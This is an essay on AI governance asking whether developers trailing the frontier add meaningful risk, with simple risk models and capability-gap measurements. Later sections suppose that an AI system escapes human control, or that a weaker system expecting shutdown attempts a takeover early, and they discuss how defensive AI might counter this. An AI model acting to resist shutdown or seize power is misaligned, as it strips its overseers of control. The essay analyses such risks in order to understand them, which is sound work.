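# Do laggard AI developers matter when the most capable systems belong to a few leaders?

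## The claim that only frontier developers matter

Developers of large AI systems differ in how capable their systems are and how carefully they handle them. People in AI governance have long disagreed about how these two differences combine to affect safety. One question is whether to worry more about a developer that tests little and protects its models badly, but whose best system is about six months behind the world's best, or about a moderately careful developer that owns the world's best system.

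Some people think the field is only as safe as its most careless developer. Others reply that a careless developer can do less harm with a weaker system. They think the risk depends on the least careful of the leading developers, and that the laggards hardly matter.

### Some terms

A frontier model is one at or very near the highest capability that any developer has reached, and a frontier developer is a firm whose best model is a frontier model. A laggard is a developer whose best model trails the frontier by months or more. This distance is called the capability gap, or lag, and is usually counted in months. The term "laggard" refers only to capability, so a laggard can be more careful than a leader. Care here means the share of a system's potential harm that its developer prevents, whether through testing, security, restraint or safeguards.

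Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse, filtering requests and monitoring use. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its best public model, Anthropic warns that people could misuse the model's skills in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry for large cyberattacks or bioweapons. When Anthropic's filters flag a question in these areas, an older and weaker Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic also sells Claude Mythos 5.2, but only to organisations it has vetted. The technical site TecAdmin (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model with fewer of these protections. One firm can therefore offer the same capability under two quite different levels of protection.

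A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. Most leading developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer's filters and monitoring don't travel with the file, and nobody can recall it. (Open weights are not the same as open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the account of training data that the standard definition of open source asks for. A person who wants to misuse a model doesn't need that account.)

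Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two developers can get quite different capability from the same amount of compute, but a developer can estimate compute before training starts, which makes it useful to legislators who want a rule that picks out the leaders.

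### Weakest links and best shots

The worry about the careless laggard rests on weakest-link aggregation, the assumption that a group is only as safe as its least careful member. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the idea in 1983 in work on public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. Economists had usually assumed that a community gets the sum of its members' contributions. Hirshleifer described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets the smallest contribution, so if each household maintains one stretch of a sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, the community gets the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success serves everybody.

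The two rules give people different reasons to act. A household on the sea wall can't rely on its neighbour's extra height, so it has a strong reason to keep its own section high. A laboratory in the vaccine hunt is tempted to wait for the others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players who moved one after another. The results supported the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

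Under the weakest-link rule, if one stretch of the wall is low and will stay low, the other households gain nothing by building theirs higher. Applied to AI, the rule implies that a single incorrigibly careless developer, anywhere in the world and however weak its models, makes everyone else's care worthless. Hardly anyone believes that. The rule assumes that safety depends equally on every developer, but it depends less on a developer with a weak model than on one with a strong model. The claim that only frontier developers matter builds on this difference.

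*Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as extreme cases, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" situations in between. In a weaker-link situation, low contributions count for more than high ones but don't settle the outcome alone. Accidents and misuse at AI firms plausibly work like that. Some parts of AI safety look closer to best-shot, because if one laboratory finds a reliable test for dangerous behaviour and publishes it, the rest can use it.

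### The argument in premises

The case for watching only the leaders goes like this:

1. The harm that a system can do rises with its capability.
2. A few developers hold the most capable systems.
3. Laggards therefore handle less dangerous systems, and less is at stake when they are careless.
4. So the least careful developer at the frontier sets the risk, and the least careful developer overall does not.

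The conclusion keeps the weakest-link idea and shortens the chain, so that only the leaders are links in it.

Developers' ratings of their own products support the link between capability and danger. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, OpenAI rates both of its November models "critical" for cybersecurity risk and "high" for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the firm's first public model rated "high" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, so that danger came with greater capability. The ratings are OpenAI's own, but a firm has little commercial reason to overstate the risk, since higher ratings bring tighter filters that get in the way of paying customers.

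### Leaders and laggards in December 2026

Three American companies make up the public frontier. Anthropic presents Claude Fable 5.2 as its most capable generally available model. Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon as its strongest model (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and opened it to outside developers on 10 November (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers*, 2026). OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as "our new frontier model" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

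Each of these statements compares a model only with others from the same developer, so comparisons between firms have to come from outsiders. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads the composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that the leaders tie at 62 one setting lower. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also puts Fable 5.2 first as of 3 December, using a different index from the same firm.

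Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reported that, before the GPT-6.2 release, the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 57 and 59 on an index. Other developers' models score lower.

| Developer | Recent leading model | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Frontier; first in Raschka's comparison |
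| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Frontier; 59 in Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Frontier; successor to a model with 57 in Hindustan Times |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | Behind; 50 in Hindustan Times |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Behind; 46 in Hindustan Times; best open-weight model in Raschka |
| Amazon | Ergo | Behind; best American open-weight model in Raschka |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | Behind; 34 in Hindustan Times |
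| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | Closed weights; "frontier-class" according to TecAdmin, which gives no test scores for it |

Several other Chinese firms publish open-weight models, among them Z.ai, DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax.

Laggards are a mixed group, as the table shows. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world, and PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* reports that its Ergo model costs a tenth as much as the closed models ahead of it. Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private. "Laggard", "Chinese" and "open-weight" are therefore not interchangeable, but much of the published evidence on the gap compares open models with closed ones, so it only roughly measures how far behind laggards are. The table also covers only public models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private, so the real frontier could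 be further ahead.

### Where the premises can fail

Harm generally rises with capability, but the argument that only frontier developers matter also requires that laggards' systems be too weak to cause the harm in question. For some harms they plainly aren't. Fraudulent messages and fake intimate images, for example, take very little capability by current standards.

Cyberattacks are a more serious case. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research institute Epoch AI, includes a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Researchers gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. Such fixes show attackers where the vulnerabilities are. GLM-5.3 produced working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that the model is six to seven months behind the closed frontier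 in cyber capability. A better model could no doubt do more damage, but GLM-5.3 can already break into browsers that lack these fixes.

The leaders may not be far enough ahead for this argument to hold. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, and in July Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggested three to five. In Mozilla's September edition, the top four models were closed, the next four were open, and the best open model trailed the leader by three index points. In the November scores above, Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro were thirteen points apart. These two figures compare different models on different versions of the index, so they don't show that the gap widened, only that its measured size depends heavily on the measure and the date. If the gap is small, a laggard matters almost as much as a leader, and the usual weakest-link concern applies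 again.

Even a large gap between leaders and laggards closes. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that in May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put China six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on key benchmarks, and Axios took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei was talking about cyber capabilities and Axios about general benchmarks, and Epoch AI's cyber figure from October still falls inside Amodei's range. Either way, a laggard's systems are less dangerous only temporarily.

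A weaker model poses less risk than a stronger one only if other things are equal, and usage may not be. A modest risk can add up to a large one across many users. Axios found that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

Even if all of these points favor focusing on the leaders, the conclusion that only frontier developers matter is too strong. Two careless frontier firms are worse than one because either could cause an accident, so the risk doesn't depend only on the least careful firm. Developers also don't control everything that happens to their models after the sale. *The Factory-Gate Fallacy* is named for the belief that safety work is finished where the model is made, and it describes harm that already occurs among businesses that build on other firms' models. *Don't Just Aim for Frontier Labs* argues that safety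 specialists should spread out, as security specialists have done. Both essays are more about customers and careers than rival developers, so they don't show that laggards are dangerous, but they do suggest that safety depends on more than the care of a few frontier firms.

### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Some ask which developer has the most dangerous system today, others ask which will have it within a year or two, and others ask which developers' existence changes what everyone else does.

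Of the two developers described at the beginning, it is reasonable to think the moderately careful leader matters more today, at least for harms that only the best systems can cause. How reasonable depends on how steeply harm rises with capability and how much of that harm moderate care fails to prevent.

In a year or two, the careless developer will probably have a system as capable as the leader's is now, and it may be no more careful than it is today. The leader may still have the most dangerous system, but the older capability could also be dangerous if the rest of the world hasn't used that time to prepare.

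A recent scare over encryption shows why the interval between leaders and laggards matters. American security agencies issued a joint statement on advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and large technology firms urged a rapid move to new encryption methods. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, concluded in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities nobody planned for, and that some would be far more frightening if closed American models did not have a large lead. His argument for valuing the lead also implies that laggards matter, because a lead is only worth having if there is something to fear when laggards gain the same abilities.

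A laggard can also raise the risk without holding the most dangerous system, by making the leaders hurry. *Competitively Irresponsible (2025)* studies this in a formal model in which several players develop a risky technology and then use it to compete. Each player decides how tightly to restrict the technology. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but the technology less useful in the contest. In any pure-strategy equilibrium (where each player makes a definite choice and none would gain by changing it alone), all players choose the same level of restriction, even when some care much more than others about avoiding catastrophe. If real firms behaved like this, it would make little sense to watch only those that care least. But the result is about players who are in the contest, and a firm too far behind to win customers from the leaders may not be one.

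How far behind a developer must be before it stops mattering also depends on how hostile the rivalry is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model states that race to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable laggard in a highly hostile rivalry may use it while still behind. The model applies only loosely to AI firms, because it is about great powers, and companies that compete for customers have different things to lose.

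## How a lag changes each developer's share of the risk

How careless a laggard must be to add more risk than a moderately careful leader depends on how danger grows with capability. People who disagree about laggards often make different assumptions about that growth. Simple models show how the answer changes with these assumptions. Unless a source is named, their numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

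### Why leaders usually meet new dangers first

The idea that a lag lowers risk assumes that leaders reach dangerous capabilities first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why we should usually expect this. The argument starts from the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because computing became cheaper and better algorithms needed less of it.

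In the notation of Pilz and colleagues, an investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations of computing, and b operations yield a performance of p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time. As they do, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, and this keeps the biggest spenders ahead.

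Their example has a large investor, an ordinary company and an individual, each with a constant budget. Capability X appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, then the individual. By then the large investor is well past X. If X is dangerous, the large investor faces the danger first and everyone else faces it eventually.

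The same reasoning can be used to estimate the lag caused by a smaller budget. If the cost of a given performance halves every H months, a developer with 1/R of the leader's budget reaches that performance H × log₂(R) months after the leader. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the computing needed for image recognition halves every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every 6.5 months, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would trail by about 22 months. The average lag Epoch AI reports for open-weight models is only four months. Costs may have fallen faster for language models than for image recognition, or laggards may have quicker ways to catch up than waiting for training to get cheaper.

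Pilz and colleagues discuss several such ways, including published parameters and theft. They also note that a lead grows when leaders raise their spending faster than others, and shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so leaders have little room to do better. Some dangerous capabilities may not need much computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. So "leaders first" is a poor rule for specialised biological tools, though it is a good one for general-purpose models.

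### When danger grows steadily

Let the danger of a system be the harm it would do each month if its developer took no care at all, and suppose that danger at the frontier doubles every D months. Let k be a developer's carelessness, the share of that harm which it fails to prevent. A developer that prevents 90% of the harm has k = 0.1. A laggard that is L months behind has a system as dangerous as the frontier system was L months ago, so:

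- leader's risk = k₁ × danger at the frontier today
- laggard's risk = k₂ × danger at the frontier today × 2^(−L/D)

The laggard adds more risk than the leader only if k₂/k₁ is greater than 2^(L/D).

| Lag (L) | Doubling time of danger (D) | Times as careless the laggard must be to equal the leader | Laggard's share of the pair's risk if both are equally careless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 | 33% |
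| 7 months | 4 months | 3.4 | 23% |
| 12 months | 4 months | 8 | 11% |
| 4 months | 12 months | 1.3 | 44% |

These lags are all within the range of published estimates. The doubling times are pure guesses, and they matter just as much. With a lag of four months, the laggard must be twice as careless as the leader to pose the same risk if danger doubles every four months, but only 1.3 times as careless if it doubles once a year.

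Whether a laggard can be eight times as careless as the leader depends on how careful the leader is. If the leader prevents half of the potential harm, a laggard that prevents none is only twice as careless. With a doubling time of four months, that leader adds more risk than any single laggard seven months behind could. If the leader prevents 95% of the harm, a laggard without safeguards is 20 times as careless, and it adds more risk than the leader until it falls more than 17 months behind (4 × log₂ 20). The case for ignoring laggards therefore weakens as leaders become more careful.

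Many benchmark results grow at a fairly regular pace, but their doubling time can't simply be used as D, because a benchmark result can double without the danger doubling. Suppose some measure m, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, doubles every four months, and danger rises in proportion to m^a, where a can't be determined from the benchmark. Danger then doubles every 4/a months. If a is 2, danger doubles every two months, and a laggard four months behind must be four times as careless as the leader to pose the same risk. If a is one third, danger doubles every twelve months, and the laggard need only be 1.3 times as careless.

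The value of a may also not be constant. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, such as a model's error in predicting the next word, from capabilities, the problems it can solve in the world. Performance improves smoothly, but a capability can appear fairly suddenly, as when language models learned to add three-digit numbers. (They add that most of these jumps are fast but continuous improvements.) Harm also requires someone who wants to cause it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considers the objection that few people who want to kill on a large scale have the patience for a biological project that takes months, even with an AI guiding them. If that is right, capability could double several times while the danger barely changes. Amodei thinks this is weak protection, since ideological terrorists have shown that they can be patient.

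### When danger starts at a threshold

The risk from biological weapons may jump suddenly rather than grow steadily as models improve. Amodei believes that models are approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree but no training in biology through the whole process of making one. Someone who gets only nine tenths of the way has no weapon, so most of the danger may come when models can help with the last tenth.

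In the simplest threshold model, systems pose no danger below a certain level of capability and constant danger above it. If a laggard crosses that threshold six months after the leader, then in the 24 months after the leader crosses, the leader's systems are dangerous for all 24 months and the laggard's for 18. The laggard therefore adds as much risk as the leader over that period if it is 24/18, or about 1.33, times as careless.

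For a lag of L months, the figure over a period of T months is T/(T − L). A six-month lag gives 2 over one year and 1.11 over five, so the protection from a lag shrinks over time. It shrinks because, once both developers are past the threshold, the leader's newest system is no more dangerous than the laggard's, at least for the harm in question. Under steady growth the protection lasts, because the leader's newest system is always more dangerous. The relevant lag also differs slightly between the two cases. Under steady growth it is the backward-looking gap, or how long ago the frontier stood where the laggard stands now, while with a threshold it is the forward-looking gap, or how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's current level. These gaps are equal only if the laggard keeps pace.

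On these figures a lag of a few months hardly seems worth having. But other people can use those months. Suppose that defences, such as software patches, vaccines or checks on orders for DNA, halve the remaining danger every B months from the day the leader crosses the threshold. When the laggard arrives, L months later, its starting danger is only 2^(−L/B) of what the leader's was. With a six-month lag and a 24-month period:

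| Defences halve the danger every | Laggard's starting danger, compared with the leader's | Times as careless the laggard must be to equal the leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 100% | 1.3 |
| 24 months | 84% | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 71% | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 50% | 2.1 |
| 3 months | 25% | 4.0 |

The leader benefits from the same defences once they exist. What the laggard misses is the first six months, which are the worst.

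Defences can only start when somebody knows what to defend against. Pilz and colleagues call the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious people a critical period, and warn that developers who don't test rigorously may not learn what their models can do until after release. If the leader takes three months of the six-month lag to notice the danger, and defences then halve it every six months, the laggard starts at 71% of the original danger, instead of the 50% it would be if defences had started immediately. A leader's testing can therefore reduce the harm that another firm's model does later, which is why Pilz and colleagues want governments to require leaders to share what they find.

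B will differ a great deal between harms, partly for reasons other than technology. Companies that make DNA to order don't need advanced AI to check whether a customer is asking for a pathogen, but Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. A law could require providers to check, but the leader's six-month head start doesn't help if legislators don't pass that law in that time.

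### When the first system decides

The steady-growth and threshold models treat the leader's risk and the laggard's as separate amounts to compare. Some people expect the first very powerful AI system to change the situation for every later one, by destroying so much that later systems hardly matter or by protecting the world against them. Call the chance that the leader's system causes a catastrophe p₁. Call the chance that an unopposed laggard's system does so p₂, and let g be the chance that the leader's success protects against later systems. Then:

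total risk = p₁ + (1 − p₁)(1 − g)p₂

The second part is the chance that the leader avoids a catastrophe, fails to protect anyone, and the laggard then causes one.

Suppose p₁ is 5% and p₂ is 30%. If the leader's success protects nobody (g = 0), the total risk is 33.5%, and the laggard contributes 28.5 percentage points of it. If the probability of protection is 90% (g = 0.9), the total is 7.9%, and the laggard contributes less than three points. The laggard adds less risk than the leader only when g is above about 82%.

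The value of g also determines whether extra care by the leader or the laggard reduces the total risk more. When g is zero, halving the laggard's p₂ cuts the total by 14 points, while halving the leader's p₁ cuts it by less than two. When g is 0.9, halving p₁ cuts it by 2.4 points and halving p₂ by 1.4. Someone confident that the leader's system will protect everyone therefore has good reason to concentrate on the leader, while someone who thinks g is near zero should worry mostly about the careless laggard.

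The length of the lag isn't in the formula, but it affects g because protection takes time to build and put in place. A leader six weeks ahead may not have time to do either.

The formula also supports an uncomfortable argument for going ahead. If a leader finds its system too risky and never uses it, p₁ is zero. But the leader then has nothing to protect anyone with, so g is also zero and the total risk is the laggard's full 30%. On these numbers, going ahead would be safer than holding back as long as g is above about 12%. This argument is convenient for any firm that wants to go ahead, and it depends on p₁ being as low as the firm thinks. It also treats p₂ as fixed, although a leader that holds back might use the time to persuade others to stop or to make their systems safer. Pilz and colleagues consider such a joint pause, but they think it would work only while few developers have the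 capability and that falling training costs would gradually weaken it.

### Can a leader's system protect against a laggard's?

The best evidence for a high g comes from cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. A strong model can find a flaw before a weaker one exploits it. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader whose model is barely better can still run many more copies of it. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one system found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%.

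That leaves 39% of the flaws unpatched, and an attacker may need only one. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) describes this as the attackers' historical advantage, because defenders must secure everything while attackers need to succeed only once. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that an attack usually takes several steps, each of which gives defenders a chance to catch it. If defenders have a 99% chance of fixing each of 100 flaws, there is still a 63% chance that at least one remains. If an attack takes five steps and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each, they catch the attack 67% of the time. Which side has the advantage depends on the number of flaws, the number of steps and what happens after detection.

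*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested whether AI gives attackers an advantage, using live contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computers at the same time. Critics of AI have argued that it does, because repairs are slow and expensive, attackers can rerun an unreliable tool until it works, and defenders must keep their services running throughout. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if the service stayed up, they found no statistically significant difference between the defenders' success and the attackers' success in getting in. Attacks with several stages often failed to finish within the 15 minutes allowed. The result is some evidence against the claim that AI always favours attack, but it is a weak reason to expect a high g, because real attackers have much more than 15 minutes and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two sides are equal.

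Strong defensive AI also has to reach the people under attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports an IBM finding that organisations which use security AI extensively save over two million dollars per breach on average, but argues that the benefit goes to whoever can get, afford and operate the most capable systems. Hospitals and small public bodies with old software often can't. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about such organisations, notes that the world has more vulnerabilities than attackers can exploit. If so, attackers have been limited by a shortage of labour, which even a second-rate model can supply. A leader's model might therefore protect banks from attackers using a laggard's model but leave hospitals exposed.

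A careful leader that restricts its best cyber model to vetted customers reduces the harm its own system does, which lowers k₁ or p₁. But the restriction also keeps the model from some of the people who will have to defend themselves against the laggards' models, so it may lower g.

Hardly anyone in this debate expects a high g in biology. Amodei's reason is that a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise across whole populations, and much of the damage comes before they manage it. He is more hopeful about cybersecurity, where he thinks defence could keep up with attacks if people invest in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Pilz and colleagues make the point most relevant to laggards, that even a very good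 protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

The dispute is less settled when the attacker is an AI system that has escaped human control. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) describes an idea that would support a high g if it were true. The idea is that whatever strategy a hostile AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could use an equivalent one to gain a similar amount. A leader with a well-behaved AI and more resources than the laggard's runaway system should then keep the larger share. Wei Dai objected in the comments that people make mistakes and can't copy strategies they don't understand, so an AI that defers to them may lose to one that doesn't. Christiano replied that a deferential AI would act on what its users would want on reflection, including keeping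 control of their resources, and that he meant the idea as an assumption for use in arguments. Even if he is right, the idea covers only influence, and a person could keep most of the world's resources and still die in an epidemic.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum essay, gives a more practical reason for doubt. The owners of a defensive AI have to obey the law, so their system can't break into other people's computers or hire help with stolen money, whereas a hostile system can do both. A defensive AI that worked like a police force could act only after somebody had broken a law, and only on its own territory. The essay grants that defenders have some advantages too, such as legal money, public credibility and the cooperation of authorities.

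Its other argument, which it calls the single domain theorem, is that if an attacker can win in one area that is sufficient for a takeover, the defenders' success in all the other areas is worthless. The logic is trivial, and the hard question is whether winning in one area alone, such as cyberspace, would ever be sufficient. But the theorem does show how quickly protection can shrink. If defenders must hold four independent areas and have a 90% chance of holding each, then g is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and the total risk in the earlier example rises from 7.9% to 14.8%.

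So g is unlikely to have a single value. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* defines the balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, and shows that it changes with the attacker's aim and the opponents. In its example, an invader who wants half of a mountainous country must spend three times as much as the defender, but an invader who wants all of it need only match the defender, whose small population can't cover the whole territory. It adds that a defence against one enemy can help another. If a country seals its borders, a neighbour can use biological weapons against it with less fear that the disease will spread back across the border. A leader's AI could likewise protect well against criminals but poorly against a hostile state.

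*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side has the advantage, since the aim is to help defence either way. That is sensible advice for people who build defences, but anyone deciding whether to ignore laggards has to answer the question. The advice is also a reminder that people can change g. Pilz and colleagues expect that leaders may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them, and that some tools would need access to sensitive networks or private messages, which raises other problems.

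### Which harms fit which model

| Kind of harm | Closest model | What a lag does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Steady growth, with defences that improve | Helps most where defenders patch quickly |
| Biological weapons | Threshold, with slow defences | Delays the danger, and reduces it only if others prepare |
| Loss of control of an AI system | First system decides | Helps if the leader's system can protect against later ones |
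| Fraud, fake intimate images, discriminatory output | Threshold that most developers have already crossed | Almost nothing |

Cyberattacks vary in scale, and a better model can find subtler flaws and attack more targets, so it is reasonable to approximate risk as growing steadily with capability. But the browser exploits that GLM-5.3 produced show that a particular attack can have a capability threshold. A laggard that passes it can carry out the attack no matter how far ahead the leader is. The risk from such attacks depends mainly on how fast users install the fixes.

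Biological weapons fit the threshold model because a weapon that is mostly correct may not work at all. Amodei's main fear is that AI will give people who want to release a plague the skills to do it. At present most of them lack those skills, and the few people who have them tend to be educated and disciplined, with a lot to lose. A model that supplies the skills creates a new danger, whichever developer it comes from. Pilz and colleagues think a specialised tool that needs little computing may be enough for some steps, in which case the lag may be close to zero.

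The model in which the first system determines the outcome fits loss of control if two conditions hold: only an extremely capable AI could take power, and it would wait until it was sure to win. The essay on a multipolar world gives reasons to doubt the second condition. A weaker system that expected its developer to shut it down might prefer a small chance of success to none, or it might overestimate its abilities. Laggards' systems could then also try to take power, and quite early. Most of those attempts would presumably fail, but they could do a lot of damage first, and the risk would look more like steady growth than a single decisive event.

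When a harm needs no frontier capability, a developer's lag does not reduce its share of the risk. The most risk comes from the developer with the highest product of carelessness and use. If a laggard is as careless as the leader but has three times as many users for the same purpose, it does three times as much harm. For these harms, the usual weakest-link worry about careless developers is much closer to the truth than the claim that only the frontier matters.

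### When there are many laggards

Comparing one leader with one laggard hides the effect of numbers. The claim that the least careful frontier developer sets the risk amounts to taking the maximum: if the riskiest developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 5%, whatever the others do. But if developers fail independently, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

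1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

or 1 − Π(1 − p) for short. This is never lower than the maximum, and with many developers it can be much higher.

Suppose that three frontier developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and ten laggards each have a 1% chance. The maximum risk from any single developer is 5% with or without the laggards, but the combined probability is 14.3% for the leaders alone and 22.5% for all thirteen. Making one leader perfectly safe would lower the combined probability to 18.4%, and halving the risk from each laggard would lower it to 18.5%. Neither change would lower the maximum, because at least two leaders would still have a 5% chance.

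The combined probability overstates the risk if developers tend to fail together. In the extreme case, the only possible failure is a trick that defeats everyone's safeguards on the same day, so a catastrophe at one firm means a catastrophe at all of them, and the total risk equals the highest individual risk. Real developers fall between this case and full independence, because they share methods and sometimes whole models but make different decisions about testing and release.

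For misuse, the number of users may matter more than the number of developers. Amodei doesn't expect a biological attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he thinks the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and a few years, since the motive "only has to materialize once". If ten million people have an unprotected model, and each has a one in a hundred million chance of carrying out a major attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 10%. A single open-weight release by one laggard could give that many people an unprotected model.

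Adding laggards raises the total risk less when the first system is likely to protect against them. Suppose p₁ stays at 5% and five laggards replace the single one, each with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing stops it. The total risk rises from 33.5% to 84% when g is zero, but only from 7.9% to 12.9% when g is 0.9 and protection works against all five or none.

But g probably falls as the number of developers grows. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, another forum essay, offers some hope that a small number of parties with similar values could act together to prevent further spread once they control artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). It compares this with nuclear weapons, which only nine states have and which the world has so far survived. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky, among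 the most pessimistic writers on AI, says that at least some people at the top of leading laboratories would rather coordinate than destroy the world. His pessimism is about what happens once the technology has spread beyond them.

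## How large the capability gap is

Estimates of how far the leading Chinese models of spring and summer 2026 trail the frontier range from about six weeks to more than seven months. Most of this disagreement comes from how people measure the gap.

### Counting back and counting forward

Raschka measures the lag for each major open-weight model as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. His scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October to compare models over time on one scale.

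Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Nobody had published a better open-weight model by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which scored 323, on 1 December. Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December.

A lag counted this way grows by a day every day, then drops when a better open-weight model appears. If open-weight developers released a new best model every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would climb from 64 to 154 days between releases and average 109. Release-day figures therefore make laggards look closer than they usually are.

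A new frontier model widens the gap in points immediately, while the gap in days widens only as time passes. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368, which is 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its release did not change the gap in days, because Fable 5.1 was still the first closed model to have matched Kimi. Whether the laggards lost ground in a given month can therefore depend on which measure is used.

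Raschka's lag is a backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is less certain because it is a forecast, as scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Suppose the frontier stands at 160 points and gains 15 a year, while a laggard stands at 155 and gains 10. The backward-looking gap is the four months since the frontier passed 155, and the forward-looking gap is the six months the laggard needs to reach 160.

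Even the backward-looking gap takes some judgement to measure, because developers release models every few weeks or months and a laggard's score usually falls between those of two frontier models. Counting from the release of the higher-scoring one gives the shortest lag, and counting from the lower-scoring one gives the longest. Raschka's rule always gives the shortest. Another method is to fit smooth trend lines to both groups and measure the distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both groups alike and shows whether the gap is growing, but admits that the result depends on the choice of curve and that a smooth line hides a sudden break. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months when counted from the two neighbouring models and 6.1 months when measured with trend lines.

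Frequent releases make the choice less important. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, compared with every 213 days in the period before September 2024.

### One score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together, using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. This keeps a model from scoring lower just because it was tested on harder benchmarks, as it would with a plain average.

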